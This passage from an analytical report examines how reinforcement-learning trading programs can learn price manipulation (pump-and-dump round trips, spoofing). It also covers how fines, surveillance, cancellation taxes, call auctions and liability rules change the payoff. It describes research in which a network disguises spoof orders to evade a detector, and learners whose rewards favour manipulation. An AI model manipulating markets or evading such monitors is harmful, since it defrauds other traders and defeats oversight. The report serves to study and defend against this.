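The program calculates the targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic to keep them stable. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Training lasts 500 episodes of 21 steps each.

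At first, the learner alternated between buying and selling. By the end, it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. With equal purchases, the best expected cash flow from this pattern is 0.00051, about half that from buying for 18 steps and selling over three. The learner's preference for buying appeared in all four plotted training runs, and its trades became smaller over time.

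The model-based analyst, included for comparison, knows the price equation but not $\theta$, $\kappa$ or $\delta$. It estimates them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split evenly over the 21 steps, then runs the numerical optimiser with its estimates. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated this procedure 100 times because the results varied widely with the sample.

### Results at three levels of volatility

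The researchers tested each strategy on 1,000 new simulations. The table shows average final cash in units of 0.0001, with the p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero. For the two methods that use estimated constants, the brackets instead contain the share of the 100 repetitions in which average cash differed significantly from zero.

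| Strategy | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two speeds, true constants | 32 (0.48) | 14 (0.07) | 13 (0.01) |
| Optimiser, true constants | 48 (0.58) | 25 (0.11) | 23 (0.02) |
| Optimiser, constants estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 (46%) | −2,562 (34%) | −1,071 (54%) |
| Optimiser, constants estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 (33%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (36%) |
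| DDPG, 500 episodes | 11 (0.40) | 5 (0.01) | 5 (0.001) |

The learner made a small but statistically significant profit at the two lower volatilities. With the same number of training examples, the model-based analyst lost money at every volatility.

The paper's text does not match its table in several places. At a volatility of 0.003, the text describes the two-speed strategy as significantly profitable, although its p-value is 0.07. It describes the 5,000-order analyst the same way, but only 5% of the repetitions were significant, about what chance would produce. At 0.002, the text reports that the 500-order analyst beat the learner, but the table shows that it lost heavily and that it was the 5,000-order analyst that did better.

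Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that large volatility prevents a trader from exploiting the opportunity. For the two strategies that use the true constants, volatility has no effect on expected profit. It affects only the spread of the results, whose standard deviation is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t^2}$$

The standard deviation of the two-speed strategy's profit is about 8.8 times $\sigma$. At the highest volatility, the expected profit of 0.00104 is less than 1% of that standard deviation, and a trader would need more than 70,000 round trips to distinguish it reliably from zero. The strategy is still profitable on average, but 1,000 tests are too few to detect this.

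The highest volatility setting is also less realistic than it looks. The researchers scaled the daily volatility of Microsoft shares to the average length of a large order, which gave 0.0168 for the whole order, but their price equation applies that figure at every step. Spread over 21 steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, which is closest to the middle setting.

The analyst's huge losses come from trading too much after a bad estimate. The best trade size depends on the ratio of $\theta$ to $\kappa$. If the analyst estimates $\kappa$ at a tenth of its true value, the formula makes the purchases about 13 times too large, and the two-speed strategy would lose about 0.17, more than 160 times its best expected profit.

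Some of the learner's advantage over the analyst may come from better information rather than from reinforcement learning itself. In the model, the price that a trader pays differs from the previous market price by exactly $\kappa v_t$, with no random term, so one trade is enough to calculate $\kappa$. The learner's reward includes the exact trading cost at every step, while the analyst uses only the average price of each complete order, which mixes the effect of $\kappa$ with random price movements.

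The comparison also treats variation between samples unevenly. The analyst's figures are averages over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, while the learner's come from 1,000 tests of what it had learned and don't measure how much its profit varies between training runs.

### The sign of the reward

In the price model, $v_t$ is positive for a purchase, so the cash from a trade is $-S_{t-1} v_t - \kappa v_t^2$. The reward printed in the paper is

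$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2$$

This has the wrong sign on the price term. Apart from the trading cost, it rewards the learner for spending money on purchases and penalises it for receiving money from sales. The paper's listing of the training algorithm has the same sign but uses $S_{t-1}$. Without discounting, the rewards over a round trip in that version add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = -X_T - 2\kappa \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t^2$$

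so a strategy scores better by losing cash, as long as it does not trade too much. The pump-and-dump in the earlier example has an expected score of −0.0036, while doing nothing scores zero. Buying quickly over three steps and selling slowly over 18 would score +0.0004 and lose 0.0030 in cash.

An earlier paper, Macrì and Lillo's *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Execution when Liquidity is Time-Varying* (2024), may explain the sign. It uses the same formula for a program that sells shares. $v_t$ is the number of shares sold, so the formula correctly gives the cash from the sale.

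Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that their reward favours buying. When they trained the program with the sign of the price term reversed, which makes the reward close to the true cash flow, it tended to sell during the first 20 steps instead. In this model, slow selling followed by a quick repurchase is just as profitable as slow buying followed by a quick sale. The program therefore also moved towards a manipulative pattern when its objective was nearly right.

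However, both versions could produce this pattern without the learner discovering anything about price impact. At every step, the reward favours trading in one direction, and the forced trade in the opposite direction comes only at the end, when discounting makes it count for less. If the price is constant at 1 and the learner buys one unit in the first step, it receives a reward of about 1. Selling the unit 20 steps later gives a reward of about −1, which discounting shrinks to about −0.82. The learner therefore gains about 0.18 in discounted reward from a round trip that earns no cash, whereas the profitable manipulation earns about 0.0003 per unit.

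But a learner that responded only to this incentive should trade as much as possible. At a price of 1, a trade of about 1,667 units maximises the immediate reward, far above the limit of 15. Buying 15 units at every step and then selling all 300 would lose about 28 in cash. If the learner bought the same amount at every step, the spread of its test results implies that it bought only about 0.05 units each time. That would earn 0.00045 on average, close to the 0.0005 in the table. Any steady rate below about 0.14 units per step is profitable, so the learner found a profitable trade size as well as a direction. A starting price close to zero would weaken the incentive to keep buying and might explain the small trades, but the paper does not state the starting price.

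The results at different volatilities add to the doubt. The standard deviation of the learner's cash is about 2.6 times $\sigma$ at all three levels, which suggests that it learned nearly the same strategy each time. At the highest volatility, even 500 episodes spent entirely on the final strategy would leave a margin of error about four times the expected profit, so it is hard to see how the learner could have chosen that strategy for its profit. A pattern that came mainly from the reward formula and the forced sale would depend much less on volatility.

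It is unclear whether the program bought for 20 steps because it had learned to exploit the asymmetry in price impact. Its positive cash flow does not depend on the answer, because the tests measured cash, not the training reward. Retraining the program with linear impact would help settle the question. The strategy it had learned would then lose about 0.00024 per round trip, so a program responding to profit should stop trading. If it still bought for 20 steps and sold in the last, the reward and the forced sale would be the more likely cause. The paper does not report such a test.

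### When impact fades or accumulates

In real markets, part of a trade's effect on the price fades over time. Gatheral (2008), in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, worked out how quickly it must fade to prevent manipulation. In his model, trading at rate $v$ moves the price by $f(v)$, and after a time $\tau$, $G(\tau)$ times that effect remains.

| How impact fades | Condition for ruling out manipulation |
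|---|---|
| It never fades | $f$ must be linear |
| Exponentially | $f$ must be linear |
| As a power law, $G(\tau) = \tau^{-p}$ with $f(v)$ proportional to $v^{\delta}$ | $\delta + p$ must be at least 1, and $p$ must be at least about 0.415 |

The first condition on the power law comes from considering a trader who buys very slowly and sells quickly. If the early purchases move the price a lot for their size and the effect lasts, the trader can sell at a profit. Concave impact is therefore safe only if it fades quickly enough. The second condition comes from considering trading so fast that the order book begins to run out. Gatheral derives both by testing particular round trips, so meeting them does not rule out profit from other round trips.

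He cites estimates of about 0.6 for $\delta$ and 0.4 for $p$, which put real markets close to the limits. Tsaknaki and colleagues use a model that is far from those limits, with $\delta$ at 0.1 and an impact that never fades.

*Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) cites a later, more general result from Gatheral and others. Any nonlinear $f$ allows manipulation if the remaining effect is bounded and never increases with time. The result does not apply to the power law above, because that law grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches zero. It would apply to a formula that levelled off over the first fraction of a second, though the profit might be too small to matter after costs.

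Trading costs can remove these opportunities. Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014), in *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, found that a spread cost or an impact function that steepens at high trading rates could reduce the problem. The 2026 model has neither. A charge of 0.00016 on every unit bought or sold would eliminate the profit from the 21-step example. With a charge above about 0.0003, no two-speed round trip that buys and then sells would make money.

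A market can also have concave impact without allowing manipulation. In Guéant's model, the effect of each trade depends on how much the trader has already bought or sold. In the square-root example from the beginning of the report, four purchases of 100 shares raised the price by 40 units, but one sale of 400 lowered it by only 20. In Guéant's version, each purchase adds less than the one before, so the four together raise the price by 20. Selling the shares lowers it by 20, and the trader gains nothing. He suggests that later trades have less impact because other participants notice the trading, expect more of it and add their own orders.

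Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, reach a similar result from a model of the order book. Their model reproduces the square-root pattern seen in large orders, and they prove that it does not allow price manipulation. So evidence that large orders have concave impact is not enough to show that a learning trader could exploit it. The 2026 model also assumes that every small purchase moves the price as if it were the first.

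### Constraints on execution programs

The same incentive can affect an execution program, which buys or sells a fixed amount for a client and tries to get a good price. Curato and colleagues found that when price impact is nonlinear and fades over time, the cheapest way to buy a large position typically combined short bursts of intense buying with long periods of weak selling. In some cases the expected cost was negative, so the program could acquire the position and make money from its own price impact. Rewarding a program only for low cost could therefore teach it to trade this way.

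Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building explicit no-manipulation constraints into execution programs, or using safe reinforcement learning, but they leave both for future work. Existing safety features often have other purposes. *TT-DAC-PS* (2026), for example, describes an execution program that limits the size of each trade, to avoid trading too heavily when few others are trading, and is forced to sell anything left at the end, to ensure that it completes the order.

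A size limit would reduce the manipulation in the 21-step example, because the trader needs to sell faster than it buys. But with a limit of 0.184 units per step, the trader could buy more slowly, sell over five steps instead of three, and still expect a profit of about 0.00036, roughly a third of the original. A forced sale at the end would not help, because the trader already plans to sell everything.

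Macrì and Lillo use a more effective constraint, though they do not present it as protection against manipulation. Their program can sell any amount from zero to its remaining inventory but cannot buy, so it cannot make a round trip. In their experiments, liquidity changes over time, which can make a round trip profitable even when impact is linear. A program that could also buy might learn to exploit those changes.

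Restricting an execution program to one direction would barely limit its legitimate trading, since its job is either to buy or to sell. The constraint would not suit a market maker, which has to do both. A firm would also have to apply it across all its programs, because one could buy while another sold, and together they could complete the same round trip.

Another option is to check the simulator before training. For markets with linear impact that varies over time, Huberman and Stanzl provide a test of whether any round trip has a positive expected profit. It checks a matrix of the impact coefficients, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of periods. If the simulator passes, a program trained in it cannot learn that such round trips are profitable. If the program kept learning after deployment, the firm would also have to check the real market, where it would have only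 estimates of the coefficients.

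## Fines, surveillance and market rules that change the payoff

A firm can stop its execution program from making round trips, or take large orders away from its market maker. Regulators and exchanges usually cannot see or edit these programs, but they can still make manipulation less profitable by punishing the firm or changing how the market works.

### A fine for every second of spoofing

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, put a fine into a spoofer's objective and worked out when it stops spoofing. The trader has to sell 30 Intel shares within 300 seconds. It can post limit orders to sell, sell immediately with market orders, and keep a false buy order in the book that is large enough to make the book buy-heavy. It does not learn. It calculates its best strategy from known rates of trading and price changes, which the researchers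 estimated from Nasdaq data for October 2017. In their examples, the trader maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ X_\tau + Q_\tau (S_\tau - \Upsilon) - \phi_q \int_0^{\tau} Q_u^2\,du - \phi_f \int_0^{\tau} c_u\,du \right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the time when the trader sells its last share, or 300 seconds if it still has shares left then. $X_\tau$ is its cash, $Q_\tau$ its unsold shares, $S_\tau$ the mid-price, and $\Upsilon$ the cost per share of selling with a market order. The term with $\phi_q$ is an inventory penalty like the one in the market-making model. In the last term, $c_u$ is 1 while the false order is in the book and 0 otherwise, so the trader pays $\phi_f$ for every second it spoofs.

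One can read $\phi_f$ as the chance per second that regulators detect the spoofing, multiplied by the fine they then impose, since regulators do not fine traders by the second. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulations.

| Fine per second | Shares bought through the false order | Shares sold with limit orders | Shares sold with market orders | Proceeds before fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest trader, for comparison | 0 | 5.9 | 24.1 | $2,999.69 |
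| $0.04 | 0 | 5.9 | 24.1 | $2,999.69 |
| $0.027 | 4.5 | 15.7 | 18.8 | $3,006.76 |
| None | 9.6 | 24.3 | 15.3 | $3,011.82 |

The trader still spoofs at 2.7 cents per second but behaves exactly like the honest one at 4 cents, so it stops spoofing somewhere between the two.

The proceeds in the table leave out the fines. Judging by the rate at which other traders fill the false order, the trader spoofs for about 227 seconds when there is no fine and about 107 seconds when the expected fine is 2.7 cents per second. At that rate it would pay about $2.90 in expected fines and keep roughly $4.20 of the extra $7.07. A fine can therefore halve the time spent spoofing and still leave the practice profitable.

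Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang give two reasons why spoofing is profitable. First, the trader sells more shares with limit orders, which get better prices than market orders, and earns the spread when somebody fills the false order and it resells the shares. Second, the mid-price tends to rise while the book is buy-heavy. With the fees listed in the paper, the first reason accounts for only about 27 cents of the $12.13 gain when there is no fine, and the rising price accounts for the rest.

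The size of the price effect is uncertain. The researchers report that five minutes of spoofing without a fine raises the average final price by 52 cents, but the rates of price change they list imply a rise of only about 31 cents. They also assume that other traders always believe the false order and that the price responds to it as it would to real demand. If the effect is weaker in practice, a smaller fine would be enough.

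Spoofing that raises the price earns more for a trader with more shares to sell. At the listed rates, spoofing a neutral book earns about 0.1 cents per second for each share held. A fine of 0.45 cents per second exceeds the total gain once the trader is down to about four shares, which fits the paper's finding that at this fine the trader stops spoofing when it has very little left to sell. A flat fine therefore deters spoofing by traders with small positions first, and regulators would have to raise it in proportion to the position to deter those with large ones.

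If the trader were selling 9,000 shares instead of 30, the fine would have to be 300 times larger to create the same incentives, rising from 4 cents per second to $12. Spoofing for 227 seconds would then cost about $2,700 on average. If regulators caught one such sale in a thousand, they would have to fine the trader about $2.7 million for it.

### Fines that a learner never experiences

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang model a trader who knows the expected fine before trading starts. A reinforcement-learning trader instead learns only from the rewards it receives, so a fine can shape its policy only if training includes fines of realistic size and probability.

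Suppose a spoof earns $10, and regulators catch one spoof in a thousand and fine the trader $20,000. Spoofing then loses $10 on average. But a Q-learning program that spoofs 500 times in training has a 61% chance of never being fined, and in that case its estimated value for a spoof will be about $10. If it is fined, a learning rate of 0.1 means the estimate drops from $10 to −$1,990 in one update. The program will probably avoid spoofing from then on, so whether it learns to spoof depends mostly on whether it happens to be caught during training.

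A designer can avoid this by charging the average fine of $20 for every simulated spoof. The trader's estimate of what spoofing earns then settles near −10 after a few dozen trials. This resembles Byrd's detector-based reward, but the charge is based on an estimate of real enforcement. The result depends heavily on that enforcement estimate. If the designer assumed that regulators catch one spoof in 3,000, the charge would be $6.67 and spoofing would still earn $3.33.

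Like Byrd's detector, this method cannot deter a spoof that the simulator fails to recognise.

A program whose policy is fixed after training doesn't respond to fines. The firm pays them, perhaps years later, and has to decide whether to retrain or withdraw the program. Fines therefore influence learned manipulation mainly by changing what the firm chooses to reward and test.

### Surveillance against a manipulator that adapts

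Higher detection rates would allow smaller fines, but manipulators can change their behaviour to avoid detection. In *Market Manipulation* (2020), Wang and Wellman studied this contest using a simulated spoofer, a detector, and a second neural network that rewrites the spoofer's orders.

The researchers trained the detector to distinguish the original spoofer's orders from a market maker's. They then trained the second network to make the spoofer's orders look like the market maker's while changing them as little as possible, to preserve some of their effect on prices. After each round, they retrained the detector on the rewritten orders and repeated the process. To measure the effect, they put the rewritten orders back into the same simulated markets, with the other traders arriving at the same times and receiving the same information.

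| Trader | Average payoff | Effect on prices, as a share of the original | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original spoofer | 411 | 100% | – | 100% |
| After one round | 362 | 50% | 0.59% | 100% |
| After two rounds | 310 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| After three rounds | 303 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Same purchases and sales, no false orders | 324 | 0% | – | – |

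Each new version of the manipulator evaded the detector almost completely until the researchers retrained the detector. But disguise reduced the manipulator's earnings. After two rounds, it earned slightly less than a trader who made the same kind of trades without false orders, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Surveillance can remove the reward for spoofing even when it fails to detect the spoofer, because spoof orders disguised as honest market making move prices less. The disguised orders still had over a fifth of the original effect on prices, so other traders could lose money even if the manipulator gained nothing.

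A reinforcement-learning trader might do better than these results suggest. Wang and Wellman's network was trained only to imitate the market maker and stay close to the original orders, with no reward for profit. A program rewarded for profit might find a quite different strategy that kept more of the original's effect. The detector also had an easy task because it had to recognise only one kind of honest trader. A real exchange has thousands of firms with different habits, and a detector strict enough to catch disguised spoofing might flag many of them.

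Public data add a further difficulty because they rarely show who sent which order. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, therefore ask a different question, which is whether a given order could make spoofing profitable when it arrives. They use records of individual orders for Bitcoin and Ether on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Their neural network predicts the distribution of price changes over the next second, based on the bid-ask spread and 30 measures of recent orders. The measures for limit orders have the form

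$$\sum_i e^{-\beta t_i}\, v_i\, e^{-\eta \delta_i}$$

where $t_i$ is the time since order $i$ arrived, $v_i$ is its size and $\delta_i$ is its distance from the mid-price. Larger, newer and closer orders count for more. The constants $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how quickly the weight fades with time and distance, and the network receives measures with several values of each.

Fabre and Challet use the predicted price changes to calculate how much a spoofer could expect to gain. They find that 31% of large orders could spoof the market. It is unclear when these orders were placed, because the abstract gives December 2024 but the data section describes a week in December 2022.

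The 31% figure measures how often a large order gives a trader the opportunity to manipulate the market, not how often traders do so. An investor who honestly wants to buy a large amount could place one of the flagged orders. If a regulator investigated every flagged order, it would probably spend most of its time on honest traders. The measure would be more useful for choosing when to look closely at what a trader does next, such as selling and then cancelling the order.

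Fabre and Challet also criticise detectors that use only the volume at the best bid and best ask, as the two models by Cartea and his co-authors do. A large false order at the best price is very likely to trade, so real spoofers usually place theirs further away. A program trained to avoid a detector that monitored only the best prices would have the same reason to place its orders further away.

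### Liability without intent

Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a trader had broken the law, because US futures law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel orders, and a learning program might spoof without anybody intending it. In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) concludes from studies with his co-authors that trading algorithms pose a "serious and imminent" problem for the legal definition of manipulation, though he considers the case for reform provisional. The studies partly inspired a draft US bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act.

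Requiring proof of intent could also reward firms for not examining their programs. If a firm told its program to maximise profit and never checked how the program did so, prosecutors would have trouble proving that anyone wanted to mislead other traders. A firm that studied its program, found signs of spoofing and kept it running would be easier to prosecute.

One alternative is to define manipulation by conduct, regardless of intent. A rule could, for example, prohibit posting large orders on one side of the book, trading on the other side, and then cancelling the large orders. This would cover learned and deliberate spoofing equally. But market makers routinely post orders on both sides and cancel them when the price moves. Suppose a market maker has large bids in the book, somebody buys from it, and bad news arrives a moment later. The market maker cancels its bids to avoid buying at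 an outdated price. Its orders follow the prohibited pattern, even though it was willing to buy at those prices when it posted the bids.

A regulator could test a program more precisely than by examining its pattern of orders. The firm could retrain the program in a simulated market where other traders ignore waiting orders. If the program stopped posting large bids, it had probably been posting them for their effect on other traders. The result would not be conclusive, because a program that wasn't manipulating the market might also change its order sizes if other traders no longer reacted to what its orders revealed about its plans. Zhang's proposed test for benchmark manipulation works similarly, by removing the outside contracts.

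Another approach makes the firm responsible for what its program does. Under strict liability, the firm would pay for any manipulation, however carefully it had tested the program. Under a negligence rule, it could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable precautions. Strict liability gives a firm more reason to remove manipulation that tests might miss, but it could discourage honest market makers if courts struggled to distinguish manipulation from ordinary order cancellation. The effect of a negligence rule depends on what counts as a reasonable test.

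Azzutti's *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* recommends new EU liability rules, more power for the European Securities and Markets Authority (which coordinates national regulators), and payments to private "bounty-hunters" who help enforce market-abuse law. In the fining model, bounty-hunters would raise the probability of detection. They would also have a reason to report doubtful cases if they could collect rewards without being penalized for mistakes.

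Brokers could also act as gatekeepers, since many traders reach an exchange through them. A broker can see which customer sent each order, so it can follow a sequence that looks anonymous in public data. It could delay or refuse orders from a program that repeatedly spoofed. But a broker sees only the orders sent through it, and a trader can buy through one broker and post false bids through another. Warlick's experiments with several cooperating traders suggest that splitting up the sequence makes it harder to detect. Brokers also earn money from active customers and may not want to lose them.

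### Rules on testing trading programs

Since January 2018, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms in the EU to test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. Firms must check that the algorithm behaves as intended and does not contribute to disorderly trading. They must also monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation and review their systems every year.

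US rules place more of the duty on brokers and exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to maintain risk controls and review them regularly. The rule does not require a specific test for learned manipulation. The CFTC proposed detailed requirements for algorithmic traders in 2015, including testing, but withdrew the proposal in 2020. It instead adopted broader principles that require futures exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading.

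A test can reveal manipulation only if the test market reacts to the program's orders, so a backtest on recorded prices would miss it. The EU regulation requires a test environment separate from live trading but does not require simulated traders to respond to those orders. A useful test for spoofing would include simulated traders whose trades depend on the order book, and one for benchmark manipulation would include the firm's outside contracts.

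Programs that keep learning after deployment are harder to fit into these rules. Each update may be tiny, but together they can produce a strategy nobody tested. A firm could freeze the policy between tests, or retest it whenever its orders changed by more than a set amount.

Regulators have begun to discuss learned manipulation in public. Fishman (2025) quotes a February 2025 speech by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. Barr warned that generative AI agents told to maximise profits might converge on coordinated manipulation, which could contribute to bubbles and crashes. He was discussing hypothetical scenarios, not manipulation that regulators had observed. According to Fishman, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised similar concerns about market risk in April 2025.

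### Charging for cancelled orders

A tax on cancelled orders would make spoofing more expensive without requiring anyone to identify spoofers. A spoofer cancels far more shares than it trades, so it would pay more than an investor who posts only orders they want filled.

The Cisco example from the market-making section gives an idea of the tax rate needed. With an inventory aversion of 0.01 cents, the spoofing sequence scored about 0.046 cents better than the best honest sequence. The false order needs about 2,100 shares to make an evenly balanced book buy-heavy. The calculation below compares a spoofer trying to trade one share with one trying to trade 300, assuming the same gain per share. It also shows what the tax would cost an honest market maker that cancels 100 shares for every share it trades.

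| Shares the spoofer wants to trade | Gain from spoofing | Extra shares cancelled | Tax per cancelled share that removes the gain | Cost to the honest market maker, per share traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.046 cents | 2,099 | 0.00002 cents | 0.002 cents |
| 300 | 13.8 cents | 1,800 | 0.0077 cents | 0.77 cents |

In the first case, the tax costs the honest market maker almost nothing. In the second, it exceeds the half cent that the market maker earns from each trade, so the market maker would have to widen its spread or leave the market. The results differ because a cancellation tax works well against a false order that is huge relative to the real trade it supports, but badly against one that is only a few times as large.

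The tax would have to cover expired orders as well as cancelled ones, or a spoofer could avoid it by setting every order to expire quickly. It would not stop a pump-and-dump made of ordinary purchases and sales, or a trader that moves a benchmark by making real trades at bad prices, because neither scheme requires cancelling orders.

An exchange could reduce the harm to market makers by exempting them, but the exemption would also cover the market maker in the 2023 model, which spoofs while making markets. A narrower exemption could cover only orders that stay in the book for some minimum time. This would also protect some honest investors who change their minds, but market makers often have to cancel quickly because the price has moved.

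### Trading in batches and hiding part of the book

Most exchanges match orders continuously, so a fast program can complete a spoof within a fraction of a second. In a frequent call auction, the exchange collects orders over a short interval and then matches them at a single price. A program that can react in 33 nanoseconds, like Byrd's learner, gains little from its speed if the next auction is a second away.

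In slides on manipulation-resistant markets, Wang, who also co-wrote the study of evasion, cites research showing that frequent call markets make manipulation less common and reduce its effect on prices. The effect would depend on the auction's rules. If traders can see orders as they arrive and cancel them just before the auction, a spoofer can still display a false bid for most of the interval. If the exchange hides orders or bans late cancellations, the spoofer has to risk buying the shares.

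Auctions also have drawbacks for honest traders. A market maker that buys in one auction may have to wait until the next one to sell, while prices in related markets continue to move. Investors who need to trade immediately would also have to wait.

Call auctions offer much less protection against benchmark manipulation. Zhang's model assumes a single-price auction, and traders with large contracts still distort the price by submitting real orders. If a benchmark came from only one of many short auctions, the trader would know which auction to concentrate its purchases in. Averaging the benchmark over many auctions would help in the same way as a longer fixing window.

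An exchange can also keep continuous trading but show less of the order book. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman, 2018) studies a market that hides the best prices and shows only the orders behind them. Spoofers in the earlier simulations placed their false bids just behind the best bid, so that genuine bids would trade first. Under cloaking, a spoofer who wants its order to be visible has to place it without knowing exactly how many genuine orders are ahead of it. According to the paper, this increases the risk that the false order will trade.

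Wang and colleagues also let the spoofers respond by sending orders that probe for the hidden prices, and found that the effort and risk of probing exceeded the gains. This makes the result more convincing than a test against a spoofer that never adapts. However, the researchers designed the probing strategies themselves, and a learning program might find ones with less effort or risk. Hiding orders also takes information away from honest traders, who use the order book to judge what price they need to offer.

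### How market makers reduce the gains from spoofing

Liquidity can protect a market without hiding anything. Gu and colleagues varied liquidity through a market maker that posts eight buy orders and eight sell orders around its estimate of the security's value. They changed the gap between its lowest sell order and highest buy order, and the distance between neighbouring orders. The market is more liquid when these are smaller.

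For each of the nine combinations, the researchers searched for the price at which a spoofer should sell. The table shows how many ticks above the estimated value that price was.

| Distance between the market maker's orders | Gap of 16 ticks | Gap of 64 ticks | Gap of 256 ticks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ticks | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 50 ticks | 40 | 80 | 110 |
| 100 ticks | 100 | 110 | 140 |

In the most liquid market, the spoofer does best by asking 10 ticks above value, because the market maker offers shares at similar prices and buyers take the cheapest first. In the least liquid market, it can ask 140 ticks above value. It sells fewer shares there but earns much more on each.

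The false bid works by changing what other traders believe. Half of the 24 background traders estimate the chance that a bid at price $p$ will succeed:

$$\frac{\text{successful bids at } p \text{ or less} + \text{sell orders at } p \text{ or less}}{\text{the same orders} + \text{rejected bids at } p \text{ or more}}$$

The longer a bid goes unfilled, the more it counts as a rejection. Suppose a trader remembers six orders that suggest a bid will succeed and two rejected bids, so it estimates a 75% chance of success. A false bid for 200 units that has waited for 50 time steps adds the equivalent of 20 rejections, and the estimate falls to 6/28, or about 21%. The trader concludes that it has to bid more. The market maker's sell orders have the opposite effect, because they are evidence that buyers can trade at lower prices.

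Spoofers gained more from speed in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that could revise its orders about every 50 steps earned 34.5% more than one that did so about every 167 steps, compared with 12.6% more in the least liquid market. It also sold about 1.5 more units in the most liquid market and 0.5 more in the least liquid. A rule that slowed order changes would therefore reduce profits by a larger percentage in liquid markets, where spoofing was already less profitable.

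Liquidity did not eliminate those profits. All three spoofing strategies that Gu and colleagues tested made money in all nine markets. Some of that money may not have come from spoofing, since a trader who sells above value could profit without any false bids. They compare each market with one that has no spoofer, so they do not isolate how much the false orders contributed.

More liquidity also made the false bids safer for the spoofer. The market maker often posted the best bid and quickly replaced it after a sale, so incoming sales rarely reached the false order behind it. In this experiment, the market maker's influence on prices mattered more than the protection it gave the spoofer.

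An exchange that wants this protection has to keep market makers trading, especially when volatile prices give them the most reason to leave. It could pay them to post orders close to the market price. A cancellation tax high enough to drive market makers away could make spoofing more profitable for any trader still willing to pay it.
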